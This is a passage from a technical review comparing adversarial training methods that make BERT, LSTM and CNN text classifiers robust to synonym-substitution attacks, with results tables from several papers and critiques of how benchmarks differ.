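Most of the improvement came from training on newly altered texts with their correct labels, which alone raised the CNN's accuracy under attack from 37.5% to 78.0%. Logit pairing added another 10 points for the CNN and 5 for the LSTM, but only 1 for the bidirectional LSTM, a gain well within sampling error.

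TRADES and clean logit pairing may have done poorly because they leave out the label loss on altered texts. In the table, every method that included this loss reached at least 73.5%, and neither of the two without it passed 46%. This explanation is simpler than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that text needs more specialized methods than images. Clean logit pairing compares two unrelated, unmodified texts, so the model never sees an attack. The version of TRADES tested here adds the distance between the two sets of logits to the ordinary loss on the original text. Apart from the missing loss, it differs from ATFL only in how the terms are weighted. Wang and colleagues don't report the weight they gave to the distance, and a larger one might have worked better.

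ATFL was not sensitive to its weights, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. As either varied from 0.1 to 0.9, the CNN's accuracy stayed between 85.5% and 88.0% under each of three attacks. Even at $\lambda=0.1$, its accuracy under FGPM was 8 points higher than with plain adversarial training.

Results on the other datasets were similar. Under the improved genetic attack, ATFL raised the CNN's accuracy from 36.5% to 98.0% on DBPedia and from 3.5% to 62.5% on Yahoo! Answers. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points across the nine combinations of network and dataset.

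The attacks barely lowered accuracy in these tests. On AG News, the CNN trained with ATFL classified 89.0% of the 200 sampled texts correctly before any attack and 88.0% under each of the five attacks, a difference of two texts. Such a small drop can mean that a defence works or that it hides weaknesses from the attacks, a possibility discussed in a later section. The tests were also easier for the model because, at least under FGPM, the attacker chose from the same synonym lists that the model had trained on.

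On longer texts, ATFL looks less impressive. Bouri and Saoud list results for IMDB based on 1,000 reviews:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| | ATFL | 85.0% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| LSTM (two-way) | Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| | ATFL | 85.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |

The gain in robustness is still very large, but the models lost 4 to 5 points of clean accuracy and the attacks succeeded on many more texts. Bouri and Saoud's figures for ordinary training and ASCC exactly match those that Yang, Wang and He published in 2022. The ATFL figures therefore probably come from the same tests, in which attackers and defenders shared synonym lists. Bouri and colleagues repeat the same numbers in 2026, so the later papers add no independent check.

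### Why FGPM doesn't fit BERT

Wang and colleagues tested only CNNs and LSTMs. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), FGPM works only for models whose input vectors don't depend on context. That can't fully explain the difficulty, since BERT also looks up a fixed embedding for each word piece before it mixes in the context. Ivgi and Berant (2021) point out a more concrete obstacle, the word pieces themselves, in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. If a word is one piece and its synonym is two, you can't subtract their embeddings to get a shift, so the dot product is undefined.

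Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, got round this by giving the gradient a smaller job. Their attack, A2T ("attacking to training"), uses it only to decide which words to replace first. The importance of a word is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient,

$$I(w_i)=\lVert g_i\rVert_1,$$

averaged over the word's pieces if it has several. One forward-backward pass ranks the whole text, where TextFooler runs the model once for every deleted word. A2T then goes down the ranking and tries out synonyms on the model, taking them from counter-fitted vectors and keeping only those with the right part of speech. It also replaces the large network that TextFooler uses to compare sentences with a smaller one that needs a tenth of the memory.

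Attacking BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 seconds with TextFooler using the gradient ranking, and 5,988 seconds with A2T. Even A2T takes about 6 seconds per review, which is too slow to attack every text at every update. Yoo and Qi therefore generate new altered texts once per epoch. They train for one ordinary epoch, then three adversarial ones. Each adversarial epoch starts with attacks on the training texts in shuffled order, until the number of successful attacks equals 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the altered texts from those attacks together with all the originals.

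Yoo and Qi aim to generate 4,000 altered texts from their 20,000 IMDB training reviews. A2T succeeded against ordinary BERT on 42.9% of test reviews. At that rate, it would have to attack about 9,300 training reviews, which would take 15 or 16 hours at the measured speed. They shorten this by splitting the attacks across several processors. Successes become rarer as the model becomes more robust. At the final success rate of 12.7%, even attacking the whole training set would yield only about 2,500 texts.

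The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training, so lower is better. MR is a set of short film reviews, and PSO is a wide-search attack that takes its replacements from a different dictionary:

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
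| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

A2T training works well against the A2T attack and on the IMDB dataset, where it raises accuracy under TextFooler from about 14% to 32%. On MR and SNLI, however, TextFooler and PWWS succeed almost as often as they do without A2T training. A2T's strict filters probably explain much of this. They keep the altered texts close to the originals, which helps keep the training labels correct, but the model never trains on the looser replacements that TextFooler allows.

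Any extra variety in the training data would have produced some of the benefit on IMDB. When Yoo and Qi added texts translated into German and back instead of adversarial ones, the A2T attack's success rate fell from 42.9% to 33.1%.

With A2T training, BERT's clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three datasets and fell by 0.1 on SNLI. A variant that uses BERT to generate the replacements lowered clean accuracy on all four, by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT often produces words that fit the sentence but change its meaning, which makes the training label wrong. They also found that altering more than 20% of the texts did not further improve robustness on IMDB.

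### Fresh texts or texts made once?

Yoo and Qi tested the A2T-trained model on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT, and it classified 94% of them correctly. But when TextFooler attacked the A2T-trained model directly, it succeeded on 66% of the reviews it attacked. Attacks made against another model are therefore a poor test of a defence, which fits the earlier explanation that outdated adversarial texts are poor training material.

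*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports another small improvement from retraining on altered texts generated once. For BERT on IMDB, attack success rates of 83% to 86% fell by 5 to 9 points. This experiment, like the earlier ones, didn't test whether fresh texts from the same attack would work better.

Ivgi and Berant made that comparison with BERT on IMDB and SST-2 and with RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In the "made once" setting, they trained a model, attacked every training text, and trained a new model on both the original and altered texts. In the "made anew" setting, half of each batch consisted of texts altered to fool the current version of the model.

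They used TextFooler's search and one of their own, best-first search over a factorized graph (BFF). BFF keeps a list of all the altered versions it has tried and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. If a series of replacements stops lowering that probability, BFF goes back to an earlier version, which a greedy attack can't do. In training, each search could run the model up to 1,000 times per text. They also tested random combinations of synonyms.

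All methods used the same synonym lists, filtered for part of speech, fluency and similarity of meaning, and could replace at most 10% of the words. Ivgi and Berant chose strict filters because TextFooler's usual ones allowed replacements such as "unconvincing" for "compelling". Graduate students correctly labelled 98% of sampled original IMDB reviews and 96% of sampled reviews altered by BFF. On BoolQ, the figures were 89% and 83.5%, so some of the altered paragraphs may no longer support the original answer.

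In the table, a text counts as correct under attack only if the model withstood both BFF and TextFooler. Training time is a multiple of the time for ordinary training:

| Altered texts used in training | IMDB: accuracy under attack | IMDB: training time | BoolQ: accuracy under attack | BoolQ: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 1 | 50.0% | 1 |
| 4 random versions, made once | 57.0% | 4.5 | 58.4% | 5.1 |
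| 12 random versions, made once | 60.1% | 11.5 | 63.0% | 13.2 |
| TextFooler, made once | 49.0% | 56.1 | 61.5% | 8.6 |
| BFF, made once | 54.3% | 60.0 | 62.3% | 63.2 |
| TextFooler, made anew | 67.4% | 58.0 | 65.3% | 28.1 |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, made anew | 68.5% | 249.3 | 66.0% | 280.4 |
| BFF, made anew | 78.9% | 270.7 | 68.7% | 215.9 |
| FreeLB (embedding shifts) | 62.5% | 1.8 | 55.8% | 3.9 |

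The two TextFooler rows for IMDB are the clearest comparison. Training took almost the same time in both settings, but accuracy under attack was 18.4 points higher with fresh texts. With BFF the gain was 24.6 points, though training took more than four times as long. The differences were much smaller on BoolQ. On SST-2, where the average sentence has fewer than three replaceable words, the best method improved on ordinary training by only 4.8 points. Clean accuracy hardly fell with any method, and on BoolQ it rose by 1 to 2 points.

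Making new altered texts each epoch also adds variety, since over three epochs the model sees three versions of each text instead of the same one three times. Variety helps: going from one random version of each text to four raised accuracy on IMDB from 50.3% to 57.0%. But twelve random versions reached only 60.1%, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the 67.4% reached with fresh TextFooler texts.

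These results make it hard to justify searching for damaging texts and then using them only once. On IMDB, training on four random versions of each text did better than training on TextFooler's versions, took less than a tenth of the time, and needed no attack. FreeLB was faster and did better still on IMDB, but the random versions beat it on BoolQ. Ivgi and Berant present FreeLB as far weaker than discrete training, despite its IMDB result. They ran it without a limit on the length of the perturbation. Its gain of 21 points on IMDB is much larger than the 5 points that Liu and colleagues measured there, perhaps because Ivgi and Berant's attacks could change so few words.

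Ivgi and Berant trained most models three times, but trained with each "made anew" method only once on IMDB and BoolQ because of the computation required. Across the repeated runs, accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of about 2 points or less. The large gaps on IMDB are therefore reliable, but the 3.4-point gap on BoolQ between BFF and TextFooler texts made anew could be chance.

Fresh texts also helped against a genetic attack that none of the models had trained against. On IMDB, accuracy under this attack was 54.1% after ordinary training, 56.7% after training with TextFooler texts made once, 73.7% with fresh TextFooler texts and 81.9% with fresh BFF texts. The attack still used the same synonym lists and 10% limit, and Ivgi and Berant leave attacks with other lists to future work.

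## Which methods hold up best when tested under the same attacks?

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own new method, often with a synonym list shared by attacker and defender. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences for BERT against the same three attacks, without giving any of the defences the attackers' synonym list. FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB with no limit on the length of the perturbation, got most of the highest scores. But Li and colleagues devised FreeLB++ themselves and tuned its number of steps, while mostly using the settings from the original papers for the other defences.

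### Limits on the attacker

Many attacks have no cap on how many words they change, and some end up replacing every word in a text. Li and colleagues set four limits:

- The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, as measured by a neural network that compares sentences.
- Each word can have at most 50 synonyms.
- The attacker can replace at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB.
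- The number of queries can't exceed 50 times the number of words.

For texts of average length, these limits allow about 13 replacements and 2,200 queries on AG News, and about 21 replacements and 10,400 queries on IMDB. Li and colleagues chose the limits on synonyms and replaced words by looking for the point where raising them further hardly lowered ordinary BERT's accuracy. These two limits should therefore rule out the most extreme changes without weakening the attacks much.

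The three attacks, TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, are all greedy. Li and colleagues also tried two attacks with a wider search, but these were slow and did poorly within the query limit. A defence that does well in the benchmark could still fail against a wider search with more queries.

### Results on AG News and IMDB

The table gives accuracy under attack on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Data augmentation adds texts altered by an attack to the training set, which requires knowing the attack in advance. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of each text and combine the predictions. SAFER replaces words with synonyms, and RanMASK hides words.

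| Training | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: TextBugger | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: TextBugger | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
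| TAVAT | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ beat every other defence by more than 10 points under TextFooler and TextBugger. But under BERT-Attack it trailed RanMASK by 7.7 points. It also trailed FreeLB, the method it was meant to improve, by 2.1 points, though that gap is within sampling error.

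On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks, but only its 5.8-point lead over SAFER under TextFooler is larger than sampling error. FreeLB++ needs extra computation only during training, whereas SAFER runs the model on 16 copies of every IMDB review it classifies and 100 copies of every AG News text.

The ranking of the older methods depends on the dataset. Data augmentation beat PGD by 13.8 points under TextFooler on AG News but trailed it by 7 on IMDB. An IMDB review is nearly five times as long as an AG News text, so it has far more synonym combinations, and a fixed set of altered texts covers a smaller share of them.

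### How FreeLB++ differs from FreeLB

FreeLB++ leaves out the projection that keeps FreeLB's perturbation within the limit $\varepsilon$, and it takes more ascent steps: 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. The perturbation still can't grow without bound. Every ascent step adds a shift exactly $\alpha$ long, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Two shifts added together can't be longer than the sum of their lengths, which gives

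$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\lVert\delta_{t-1}\rVert+\alpha\le\lVert\delta_{t-2}\rVert+2\alpha\le\dots\le\lVert\delta_0\rVert+t\alpha.$$

If the random start $\delta_0$ is small enough to ignore, the perturbation after $t$ steps is at most $t\alpha$ long. It reaches that length only if every step points the same way. In the earlier two-number example, two steps of 0.3 reached 0.594 before the projection, just short of the 0.6 maximum.

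*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) lists 0.03 as the default step size in the benchmark's software. If FreeLB++ used that default, 30 steps could move the embeddings by at most 0.9, and ten steps by at most 0.3. Even if the full 0.9 were applied to a single word, it would be less than the average distance of 1.16 between a moderately common word in BERT and its nearest neighbors. FreeLB++ would then rarely train on embeddings as far from the original word as a synonym is, and its protection would have to come from flattening the loss over a wider region.

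Li and colleagues also varied the limit for both PGD and FreeLB on AG News:

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | TextFooler: PGD | TextFooler: FreeLB | BERT-Attack: PGD | BERT-Attack: FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 42.5% |

The last two rows are identical because the steps never add up to 1, so a limit of 1 has no effect.

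Under TextFooler, FreeLB leads PGD by 8.7 points at the smallest limit and trails it by 7.5 at the next. Without a limit, the difference between them is within sampling error. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 45.2% for PGD in that test, but their attack success rate of 55.3% would leave at most 44.7% of texts correctly classified. Either the accuracy is slightly wrong or the success rate is wrong. If the success rate is right, PGD's accuracy was about 42.6%, still within sampling error of FreeLB's.

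Much of the apparent advantage of "free" training in the main results comes from the size of the perturbation. FreeLB++ led PGD by 26.7 points under TextFooler on AG News, but removing PGD's limit on perturbation size raised its accuracy by about 20 points. FreeLB++'s extra steps may account for the rest. Under BERT-Attack, larger perturbations raised PGD's accuracy by 14 points but left FreeLB's about the same.

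Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, compared PGD and FreeLB++ using ten steps for each and the benchmark's limits on the attacker. Under TextFooler, accuracy averaged over three runs was 50.0% with PGD and 47.6% with FreeLB++ on AG News, but 40.7% with PGD and 48.2% with FreeLB++ on IMDB. They don't say whether they kept PGD's limit on perturbation size, so FreeLB++'s lead on IMDB could come from perturbation size or from training on the intermediate steps.

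### When more steps stop helping

More steps help only up to a point. In the benchmark, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a limit, while clean accuracy peaked at 5 for both. Li and colleagues suggest that beyond the peak, the shifted embeddings become too different from the original text for the training to be useful.

In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) replaced each such shifted embedding with the nearest entry in BERT's vocabulary. After about 30 steps, a news item saying that Tiger Woods "already lost out on the majors" read "strong lost partners love the majors". They found that adversarial training was less effective when it used enough steps that words often changed in this way.

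The example from Formento and colleagues is more extreme than the benchmark's settings because it used a step size of 5, more than 160 times the default. It still illustrates the earlier objection to simply enlarging the ball, since the perturbation led to words with different meanings. They mark TextFooler's version as a good change, but in it Woods "lost out on the commandant", so a synonym list doesn't guarantee a sensible replacement either.

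### What the attacker's synonym list is worth

Three of the defences train on synonyms, so Li and colleagues also tested them with the attackers' list:

| Training | TextFooler: own list | TextFooler: attackers' list | TextBugger: own list | TextBugger: attackers' list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 44.2% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

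Knowing the attackers' synonym list added between 7 and 16 points. All three methods then beat FreeLB under both attacks, but without the list none had a clear lead over FreeLB under TextFooler. Even with the list, none matched the 51.5% that FreeLB++ reached under TextFooler without any synonyms. The attackers' list already contained many of the defenders' synonyms, and knowing it would probably have helped more if the overlap had been smaller.

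These results are a reason for caution about the high scores in the section on synonym regions. ASCC kept BERT's accuracy on IMDB at about 65% when attackers and defenders shared short synonym lists, but accuracy was only 19.4% in the benchmark. The attacks also differed, so the lists don't explain the whole difference.

### Averaging or voting

SAFER and RanMASK can combine their predictions in two ways. They can average the logits over all the copies, as in the main results, or count how many copies vote for each label and report the shares as probabilities. The choice has a large effect on accuracy under TextFooler on AG News:

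| Defence | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 5% of words | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, hiding 90% of words | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Voting and averaging gave the same clean accuracy. Voting raises the score mainly by giving the attack less information. Suppose a replacement lowers the average probability of the correct label from 95% to 75%, but every copy still favors that label. With averaging, the attack can measure the drop, so it keeps the replacement. With voting, the correct label has 100% of the votes before and after, so the attack detects no change and tries another word.

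Voting has a smaller advantage over averaging when RanMASK hides 90% of the words, presumably because the copies then differ so much that their votes are often split. When it hides only 5%, averaging gives almost the same accuracy as ordinary BERT (19.1%), so nearly all of the gain from there to 68.6% comes from voting. An attack that needs only the predicted label might undo much of this gain. Li and colleagues recommend averaging for any comparison between defences.

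### SemRoDe: matching the features of original and altered texts

Formento and colleagues returned to real altered texts but used them differently. Their method, SemRoDe, runs an attack such as TextFooler once to alter a tenth of the training texts. BERT turns each text into a summary of 768 numbers, called features, just before it chooses a label. SemRoDe adds a penalty to the ordinary loss if the altered texts have different features, as a group, from the originals:

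$$L=L_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\operatorname{mean}\,\varphi(h)-\operatorname{mean}\,\varphi(h')\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the features of the original and altered texts, and $\varphi$ transforms them so that the comparison can capture more than simple averages. If $\varphi$ left the features unchanged and the two groups averaged $(0.9, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, the squared distance would be $0.36+0.16=0.52$. Training would then push the groups closer together.

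The penalty ignores the labels. If an attack made positive reviews look negative and negative ones look positive, the original and altered texts could have the same features overall while the model got every altered text wrong. Formento and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose matching each label separately in future work.

They tested BERT on 500 texts per dataset, with nearly the same limits on the attacker as the benchmark. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on two sets of film reviews and on AG News. The last column gives the total time on MR, including the time to make altered texts, as a multiple of ordinary training:

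| Training | MR | SST-2 | AG News | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8% | 11.4% | 30.4% | 1 |
| TextFooler texts added to the training set | 11.8% | 18.4% | 51.6% | 2.4 |
| TextFooler texts with a separate loss term | 18.4% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 3.2 |
| A2T | 13.8% | 16.0% | 41.6% | 9.1 |
| FreeLB++, 30 steps | 16.4% | 16.8% | 52.8% | 12.7 |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler texts | 39.0% | 40.2% | 69.4% | 3.4 |

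SemRoDe was much more accurate than FreeLB++ here and took about a quarter of the time. It also protected against attacks that use other synonym lists. Training on TextFooler's texts raised accuracy on MR under PWWS from 21.2% to 37.8%, even though the substitutes the two attacks list for a word overlap by only 1.6% on average.

The transfer didn't always work. When Formento and colleagues trained on PWWS texts from AG News instead, BERT's accuracy under PWWS fell from 56.2% to 45.0%, lower than with ordinary training. With RoBERTa on AG News, SemRoDe scored 61.2% under TextFooler, barely more than the 60.0% from using the same altered texts with a separate loss term.

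SemRoDe was also less accurate when the attacker used a different search method. On MR, its accuracy fell to 28.2% under beam search, which keeps several altered versions of a text at once. Standard adversarial training on the same altered texts scored 23.6%, so SemRoDe's lead was within sampling error. Under a greedy search without the initial word ranking, SemRoDe kept a clear lead, at 27.4% against 12.6%.

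The results are also hard to compare because the SemRoDe models had their first 11 layers frozen and the others did not. Freezing limits how far training can change BERT, which may have affected robustness, and the published tests don't separate the effect of freezing from that of the penalty. Each result comes from a single training run.

Ivgi and Berant saw large gains on IMDB from making new altered texts every epoch, but Formento and colleagues found no significant benefit with their method, SemRoDe. SemRoDe trains the model to match two groups of texts, so it may depend less on whether each altered text is still the worst case. MR reviews are also much shorter than IMDB reviews, which leaves fewer combinations of synonyms to find.

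### Flattening the loss in the model's weights

Flooding-X, which Liu and colleagues proposed, uses no perturbations. It builds on an earlier method called flooding, which replaces the training loss $J$ with

$$\tilde J=\lvert J-b\rvert+b,$$

where $b$ is a chosen floor. Above the floor, nothing changes. Below it, the formula reverses the gradient, so training raises the loss. With a floor of 0.10, for example, a loss of 0.08 becomes 0.12, and the next update pushes the original loss back up.

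Near the floor, training alternates between lowering and raising the loss. Let $g(\theta)$ be the gradient with respect to the model's weights and $\tau$ the learning rate. One step down followed by one step up gives

$$\theta-\tau g(\theta)+\tau g\big(\theta-\tau g(\theta)\big)\approx\theta-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla_\theta\lVert g(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The two steps nearly cancel, and the remainder moves the weights towards where the gradient is smaller and the loss flatter. The calculation assumes that both steps use the same texts, although real training uses a different batch each time. It also describes how flat the loss is when the weights change, whereas an attacker changes the input. Liu and colleagues therefore rely on experiments for the link to robustness. They report that Flooding-X gave the flattest loss of the methods they compared when they added random noise to the embeddings of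 SST-2 sentences.

The results are sensitive to the choice of floor. Flooding-X narrows the search for a good floor by checking whether an update that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on others. When this stops being true on average, the model is starting to memorize individual batches, and Flooding-X uses the training loss at that point as the floor.

Liu and colleagues report that Flooding-X had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on four of their five datasets and trained 2 to 15 times as fast as standard adversarial training. On the fifth, QNLI, it was 0.2 points behind five-step PGD. In the later comparisons by Yang, Liu and He, however, it trailed PGD.

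Xu and colleagues' method, MAWP, perturbs the weights and the embeddings together. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss and computes the gradients at the shifted weights. Like FreeLB, it uses these gradients to update the embedding perturbation and accumulates them for the next model update. It also adds up the weight shifts and subtracts the total when it updates the model.

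The table shows results for BERT after ten-step training, averaged over three runs, with the attacker under the benchmark's limits (20% of words on SST-2). "FreeLB with weight shifts" leaves out the running sum:

| Training | SST-2: TextFooler | SST-2: BERT-Attack | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 19.0% | 23.9% | 36.7% | 26.9% | 26.6% |
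| FreeLB++ | 33.8% | 27.6% | 47.6% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| FreeLB with weight shifts | 35.4% | 29.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| MAWP | 41.5% | 32.6% | 50.7% | 46.2% | 58.4% | 43.2% |

MAWP had a clear lead on SST-2 and IMDB but none on AG News. Most of the lead comes from the running sum, since the weight shifts without it added at most 4 points to FreeLB++. Subtracting past shifts that raised the loss amounts to taking extra steps that lower it, much as momentum does, so MAWP may work partly by speeding up training. A version without the running sum did need more epochs to reach a similar accuracy under attack. Comparing methods after a fixed number of epochs may therefore partly measure how far training has progressed, as with FAT.

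MAWP also needs more computation than FreeLB++. Each step takes one forward-backward pass to shift the weights and another to compute the gradients at the shifted weights, so ten steps take 20 passes instead of 10. Xu and colleagues say that training takes longer but give no times. Their SST-2 tests with different numbers of steps allow a rough comparison at equal computation. With ten passes each, MAWP scored 36.8% under TextFooler and FreeLB++ scored 33.8%, a much smaller gap than when both took ten steps.

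### A 2025 test on complete test sets

Wang and Lin ran a newer benchmark that attacked every test text in six datasets. On SST-2, PGD made little difference under TextFooler, raising accuracy from 6.6% to 8.7% for BERT, from 7.8% to 8.8% for RoBERTa, and from 8.6% to 8.7% for DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type. Under TextBugger, PGD raised BERT's accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered DeBERTa's by 0.8.

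Their settings may have been too mild to show what PGD can do. They used five steps of 0.03, which can move the embeddings by at most 0.15 beyond the random start, so their limit of 1 had no effect. They also trained for only four epochs and attacked with the attack library's default settings, without the earlier benchmark's caps.

The best methods in their comparison divide the logits by a large number, called a temperature, during training to make the model less confident. One of these was their own, so this isn't a neutral test of every method. Their version sets the temperature to

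$$T=10+0.5\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two labels, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, and the method hardly differs from using 10 throughout. Wang and Lin also describe the adjustment as lowering the temperature when the model is uncertain, but the formula raises it.

### Why scores from different papers can't form one ranking

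For BERT on AG News under TextFooler, accuracy varied widely from one test to another:

| Test | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 19.1% | 24.8% | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, with the benchmark's limits | 23.9% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, without them | 14.2% | 30.4% | 28.2% |
| Formento and colleagues | 30.4% | – | 52.8% |

BERT with no defence scores between 14.2% and 30.4%. SemRoDe scored 69.4%, about 18 points more than the 51.5% FreeLB++ scored in the benchmark, but the undefended model in SemRoDe's test also scored 11 points higher than the one in the benchmark.

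The limits placed on the attacker can affect accuracy more than the defence does. When Xu and colleagues attacked the same FreeLB++ models with TextFooler on IMDB, accuracy was 48.2% with the benchmark's limits and 15.8% without them. Even under the same limits, ordinary BERT scored 10.3% on IMDB in the benchmark and 26.9% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, although the two papers share several authors. Differences in training, the sample of test reviews or the attack software could all contribute to this gap.

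FAT's 62.3% on AG News also doesn't show that it is better than FreeLB++, because FAT trained for 30 epochs and its attacker may have had different limits. ATFL's 88.0% is even less comparable, because it comes from 200 texts, a different kind of network and an attacker who used the defender's synonym lists.

Subtracting each paper's ordinary score removes some of these differences. On AG News, FreeLB++ gained between 22 and 32 points in all three tests that used the benchmark's limits, and those tests came from more than one laboratory. Its gains on short film reviews are much less consistent. Xu and colleagues measured a gain of 13.9 points on SST-2 when the attacker could replace 20% of the words, and 1.6 points without the benchmark's limits. Formento and colleagues allowed 30% and measured gains of 5.4 points on SST-2 and 2.6 on MR. The MR gain is within sampling error, and the SST-2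 gain is only slightly outside it.

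## What happens to accuracy on unmodified text?

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unmodified pictures, but it often makes language models more accurate on unmodified text. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of picture, Shafahi and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 19.0 points with PGD and 16.7 with FreeAT. *RanAT4BIE* (Chen, Lv and Su, 2025) compares those losses with the results of Miyato and colleagues, whose single-step perturbations raised clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points on all five text datasets listed.

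The contrast extends beyond older image models. *MoAPT* (2025) adapted a model pretrained on images and text, and adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 3.0 points on average while raising robustness by 7.6. Language models can lose accuracy too. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of roughly 1% to 2%, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists lower clean performance among the drawbacks of adversarial training.

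### FreeLB's results on GLUE

The best-known gains come from FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues tested on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks with one overall score. FreeLB raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. Both RoBERTa-large scores came from combining several models.

Two of the nine tasks, RTE and CoLA, account for about two thirds of BERT's gain. Accuracy on RTE rose by 3.7 points, and the score on CoLA rose by 2.4. Both tasks have small training sets, but so does MRPC, where BERT's accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

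Zhu and colleagues also compared FreeLB with PGD, FreeAT and YOPO on GLUE's development sets, the labelled texts that researchers use to choose settings. The table gives the median score of RoBERTa-large over five runs, except that the ordinary scores are the ones RoBERTa's developers published. CoLA and STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, use correlation scores, and the other tasks use accuracy:

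| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeAT | YOPO | FreeLB (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 (1.2) |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 91.4 (0.7) |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 (0.1) |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 71.1 (0.9) |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 (0.2) |
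| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 95.0 (0.2) |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.6 (0.03) |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 (0.1) |

FreeLB has or ties for the highest score on every task, but most of the gaps are small. When Zhu and colleagues repeated ordinary training on RTE, they got a median of 85.6 rather than the published 86.6, a difference as large as many of the gains in the table. The CoLA gain of 3.1 points on the development set is well outside the variation between runs, but it shrank to 0.2 on the test set. Combining several models may have absorbed some of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues also chose the perturbation limit, step size and number of steps separately for each task. If they used the development sets to do so, those scores would overstate FreeLB's performance.

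FreeLB also raised the median scores of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on all eight tasks, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Researchers still use the original settings as a baseline. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026), for example, takes its limits of 0.15 to 0.6 from Zhu and colleagues.

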